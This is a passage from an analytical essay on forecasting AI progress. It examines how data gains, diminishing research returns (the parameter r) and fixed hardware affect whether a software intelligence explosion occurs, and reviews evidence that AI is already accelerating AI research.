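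| Model | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, original settings | AGI | 2040 |
| Full Takeoff Model, updated for faster progress | AGI | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 |
| AI 2027 timelines model | Superhuman coder | 2027–2028 |
| AI Futures Model | Superhuman coder | 2032 |

The AI Futures forecasters moved their forecast from 2027–2028 to 2032, and they attribute most of the change to better modelling of how automation speeds up research. In the earlier example, a severe ceiling on data gains moved the date by only 17 months. Assumptions about automation can therefore matter more than assumptions about data, at least until the two interact.

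In Davidson's model and GATE, research effort consists of labour and compute, and any gain from better data is part of software efficiency. The AI 2027 model extended a capability trend that already included data gains. The AI Futures Model ties data progress to algorithmic progress. All four are therefore at least as optimistic as the steady assumption, because data gains continue for as long as the rest of software improves and speed up when AI systems speed up the research.

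In the AI Futures Model, progress levels off as AI approaches "the limits of intelligence". This limit applies to capability as a whole, after AI has taken over all AI research. It doesn't represent a shortage of good data along the way.

### Research effort, diminishing returns and r

Davidson's model and GATE take their account of research from economics, where it is called semi-endogenous growth. Let S be software efficiency, which includes both algorithms and data, and let F be research effort. A simple version of the equation is:

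growth rate of S = c × F / S^(1/r)

The constant c sets the overall pace. As S rises, the same effort produces slower growth, because researchers have already made the easier improvements. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times, so a high r means mild diminishing returns.

While people do the research, F depends on hiring and budgets. Once AI systems do all of it, F also depends on S, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. If hardware is fixed, F is proportional to S, and the equation becomes:

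growth rate of S = c × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth accelerates as software improves, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If r is less than 1, growth slows because the difficulty of making improvements rises faster than the AI researchers' productivity. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady.

Equivalently, each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, and if r is 0.5, each takes twice as long.

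This simple version counts only the labour that goes into research and leaves out the compute needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives two conditions for an explosion. AI self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which is the condition on r, and researchers must be able to substitute labour for compute fairly easily. The paper estimates that they can in its baseline model, but not in the version that accounts for frontier experiments.

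The outcome in the AI Futures Model also depends on two competing rates. Its fastest scenarios usually require research taste to improve quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Depending on the settings, either AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months, or the intelligence explosion stalls until developers add more compute.

### What happens to r without data gains

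According to Davidson, a common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose software efficiency grows by 0.78 OOM a year, the sixfold rate from benchmarks, and research inputs grow by 0.52 OOM a year, an invented figure. The estimate of r is 0.78 / 0.52 = 1.5, which implies an explosion.

However, the 0.78 includes gains from better data. If two-thirds of it comes from data gains that are about to end, only 0.26 OOM a year will continue, and r falls to 0.26 / 0.52 = 0.5. The forecast then changes from accelerating to slowing progress, although no past measurement has changed.

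Two-thirds is within the 30% to 75% range estimated earlier for data's share of software progress on benchmarks. The next table shows the effect across that range.

| Data's share of software progress | r without data gains, if it was 1.5 | r needed beforehand to stay above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 4.0 |

With r at 1.5, the forecast of an explosion holds only if data supplies less than a third of software progress. If data supplies half, which is the working value, r would have to be above 2.

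Researchers who had been improving data could switch to algorithms when data gains ended. That would raise F for algorithms and make every later improvement arrive sooner, but it would not change how quickly algorithmic improvements get harder, so r would not rise.

The estimate of r is unreliable even before a forecaster subtracts data gains. With the same invented growth in inputs, the perplexity-based rate of 2.7 times a year would put r at 0.83, and Ho's best guess of 10 times a year would put it at 1.9. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Data's share is one of those assumptions, and the experiment described earlier, which uses one recipe on text collections from several years, would help settle it.

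### Davidson's case for continued acceleration

Davidson accepts much of this problem. In the September 2026 essay for Forethought that introduced the human-quality ceiling, he writes that forecasts of an intelligence explosion, including his own, extrapolate efficiency gains that may come largely from better data. If data becomes much harder to improve once AI does the research, those forecasts have been too aggressive. He still expects progress to accelerate, on the premises that AI systems can construct data above the human-quality ceiling, that doing so is harder than extracting data from people, and that the extra difficulty is about the same at every step. Each step then takes longer than it otherwise would, but it can still take less time than the step before.

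In Davidson's example, AI without a data bottleneck might take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then one month to reach superintelligence. With the bottleneck, those steps might take six months and one and a half months. Both steps take 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first.

The growth equation supports this reasoning. If every step takes more work by the same factor, c falls and r stays the same. A true ceiling instead removes the data gains from r altogether. The table compares the two cases, assuming that r starts at 1.5, the first doubling would normally take six months, data supplies half of software progress, and hardware is fixed. All times are in months.

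| Doubling of software efficiency | No data bottleneck | Every step takes 50% longer | Data gains have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| Second | 4.8 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
| Third | 3.8 | 5.7 | 24.0 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 4.5 | 30.2 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 3.6 | 38.1 |
| Total | 19.9 | 29.9 | 126.5 |

The constant extra effort adds ten months to the total, while the ceiling adds almost nine years and makes each doubling take longer than the last. If data researchers had made up half the total effort and all of them switched to algorithms, the times in the last column would halve. The total would still exceed five years, and the doublings would still get slower.

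Davidson's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the premise that the extra difficulty stays the same. It could instead grow with each step, and there are many possibilities between constant extra difficulty and a ceiling. In this example, acceleration disappears if the extra difficulty grows by more than 26% with every doubling of software efficiency. Whether it grows that fast depends largely on how quickly answers become harder to check, which nobody has measured.

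In a footnote, Davidson considers a case in which the ceiling has the opposite effect. Suppose data has been getting gradually harder to improve as it approaches human level. Past progress then already includes a small slowdown each year. If the difficulty stops increasing once data passes human level, the slowdown disappears and r rises. Davidson thinks this is less likely, because he sees a fairly sharp difference between extracting data and constructing it.

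Davidson also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's AI systems understand the Transformer well because they learned from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. When AI systems invent a technique of similar importance, no such material will exist, and a few papers written by AI will not replace it. AI systems could therefore match human researchers on familiar methods but fall behind them on methods the AI systems have just invented. Developers can respond by generating many examples of the new technique or finding training methods that need fewer. Davidson again expects a one-time slowdown, since AI will eventually learn new techniques well without human material. He would be surprised if all the data bottlenecks together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

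Fixed hardware makes the last column of the table look worse than a realistic forecast would. If hardware keeps growing, so does the number of AI researchers, and growth in software settles at a steady rate even when r is below 1:

growth of S = growth of hardware × r / (1 − r)

With hardware growing by 0.6 OOM a year, software would eventually grow by 0.6 OOM a year if r were 0.5, and by 1.8 if r were 0.75. Human researchers in the earlier example, without data gains, would achieve slower growth of 0.26 and 0.39 OOM a year. A data ceiling can therefore prevent an explosion while AI systems still make research much faster than it is now.

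### Data that AI systems cannot make for themselves

Davidson's premise that AI systems can construct the data they need has drawn the strongest objections. Some critics argue that most kinds of work take practice to do well, and that the relevant data for much of this work does not exist. A more efficient learning method does not help if there is no data to learn from. Simulations may not help either, because an AI system has to know what success looks like before it can build a useful simulation or grade the result.

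Davidson's answer depends on which work the AI system is learning. The objection is weaker for AI research than for, say, hospital management. AI companies have complete access to AI research, so they can see where an AI system fails at it and build tests and examples to correct it. Many results are also quick to check. For example, a company can train two small models and see which learns faster.

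Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, disagrees even about AI research. He told Transformer that the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion, because AI systems need data to master research. Davidson thinks money can overcome the shortage, and told the same publication that "the market economy will find a way". The article cites guesses that AI companies use about 20% of their compute to generate data, which would cost each company billions of dollars. Spending on that scale would show that companies can put large resources into the problem, but not that spending more will supply the missing skills.

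Davidson partly agrees with Reed about the period before an explosion. He thinks data bottlenecks might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data on coding but much less on research taste. The length of the delay depends on how well skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer to new tasks. If they transfer poorly, developers may have to build data for most parts of the research process. This delay would come before automated researchers could help shorten it.

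For work outside AI research, Davidson relies on more than simulation. He expects an explosion to produce learning methods that need no more examples than people do, and argues that such methods usually transfer between fields even when trained networks do not. For instance, AlphaZero's method works for several games, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Companies could then collect real examples quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience.

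Many companies may refuse to share such data, since it often gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson thinks AI developers could pay for it, or train a separate system that only the company supplying the data may use. He guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. This guess is far more speculative than the argument about r, because it depends on law, trust and employees' behaviour as well as technology.

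Forecasters should therefore choose the data assumption to suit the milestone. To forecast when AI research will be automated, they need a ceiling and renewal rate for data on coding, experiments and research judgement. If they are forecasting when most work will be automated, they also need to allow time for collecting data on other kinds of work.

### Scale-dependent gains on fixed hardware

Gains from scale-dependent algorithms, like gains from better data, might not continue during an explosion. Much of the measured value of these algorithms comes from growth in training compute, which would not occur in an explosion on fixed hardware. Attributing those gains entirely to research therefore makes the estimate of r too high.

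In September, Davidson wrote that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, from 1.5 to 0.75 in the example, and he thought it could well prevent an explosion. He classified the slowdown as a compute bottleneck because it would occur no matter how much good data developers had.

By late November, Davidson had concluded that the correction is probably small. Its size depends on how AI companies measure progress, and he guesses that they compare new methods with old ones every few months. Training compute grows little between such comparisons, so its growth inflates the measured gain only slightly. In his example, which compares methods one year apart, the gain was about a quarter smaller at the older compute scale. That would reduce r from 1.5 to 1.14, which is still above the threshold. However, an r estimated from long historical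 trends may need a much larger correction.

Data gains could make the scale problem less serious. Capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. If data gains need less growth in training compute than many algorithmic gains do, they would slow less on fixed hardware.

Suppose r is 1.5, data and algorithms each supply half of it, and fixed hardware halves only the algorithmic part. Algorithms then contribute 0.375 and data 0.75, for a total of 1.125. Progress still accelerates, but if data gains ended, r would fall to 0.375 and progress would no longer accelerate.

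Gains from distillation are an exception because better teacher models have come partly from larger training runs, so a forecaster should apply the correction for fixed hardware to those gains as well.

### Evidence that the feedback has begun

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives the best public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data on models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively estimate that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

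METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether that analysis covered data.

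Software research must more than double in speed for overall progress to double, because training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software gains must be arriving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The growth rates used earlier give a similar answer. If compute adds 0.70 OOM a year and software adds 0.78, the total is 1.48. Doubling that to 2.96 while compute still adds 0.70 requires 2.26 OOM a year from software, or 2.9 times the old rate.

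Cotra then estimates the increase in research labour. If labour and experimental compute are about equally important, labour must rise by a factor of roughly the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 today because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

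Davidson's September essay makes a similar calculation for the start of an intelligence explosion, which he places at the point where a company's AI systems could make as much progress alone as its human researchers could alone. He expects the two together to supply about ten times as much labour as before, make software progress about three times as fast and double the pace of overall progress. Anthropic's measured speed-up is close to what Davidson expected at that point, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's AI systems could match its researchers without human help.

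Critics dispute the cause more than the speed-up itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments too. He uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up, measured in orders of magnitude. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44% for AI assistance, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The distinction between labour and compute matters for a forecast because software gains can multiply AI labour on existing chips, but a company has to buy more hardware to keep increasing research compute.

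nostalgebraist's alternative, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, would attribute much of the change to a one-time gain. Nothing public rules this out. But METR's team saw internal evidence that critics have not seen, and they still attributed most of the present acceleration to AI. It is therefore more likely than not that the feedback has begun, but its strength is unclear, and one doubling of pace cannot show whether r is above 1.

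### How far faster research moves the dates

Automated researchers can test many ways of filtering, mixing and generating data. Gains from better data then come sooner, and developers reach any limit on those gains sooner too. AI systems raise that limit only if they can create kinds of data that developers could not otherwise obtain.

The invented example from earlier shows the effect on dates. The target is 6 OOM away, and each year compute adds 0.6 OOM, other software 0.2 and data 0.3. Faster research multiplies the rates for data and other software but doesn't change growth in training compute. The ceiling starts at 0.5 OOM and stays fixed in the last column. The two middle columns add a renewal rate that starts at 0.15 OOM a year and speeds up with research in one but not the other. All dates are in years from now.

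| Speed of software research | Steady | Renewal speeds up with research | Renewal stays at 0.15 OOM a year | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 3 times today's | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 10 times today's | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Faster research brings every date closer, but the fixed ceiling on data gains lengthens the wait by a growing proportion, from 26% at today's pace of research to 60% at three times that pace and 97% at ten times. Faster research raises software's share of all growth, so losing data gains slows total growth more. At today's pace, 0.5 OOM of data gains would last 20 months, compared with about seven months at three times the pace and two months at ten times.

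As research speeds up, the delay in years first rises and then falls, from 1.4 at today's speed to 1.7 at three times that speed and 1.0 at ten times. A forecaster who has moved a date earlier because AI speeds up research therefore cannot simply add the 17-month delay calculated for constant research speed.

The middle columns show why it matters who supplies new data. If AI systems write the new tasks and check the answers, renewal can speed up with the rest of research. With research at ten times today's speed, the date is then only about four months later than under the steady assumption. If renewal depends on human specialists, it will probably speed up much less. Renewal of 0.15 OOM a year then moves the date at that research speed by little more than a month compared with a fixed ceiling.

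In these rows, research runs at a constant multiple of today's speed. If AI speeds up research, that multiple rises as AI improves, and a data ceiling slows the rise. Suppose research starts at today's speed and its speed doubles with every tenfold increase in effective compute, after allowing for improvements becoming harder to find. The target is then 1.9 years away with steady data gains and 2.7 years away with the fixed ceiling. The ceiling adds about 10 months, which is a shorter delay than at constant speed but still lengthens the wait by nearly half.
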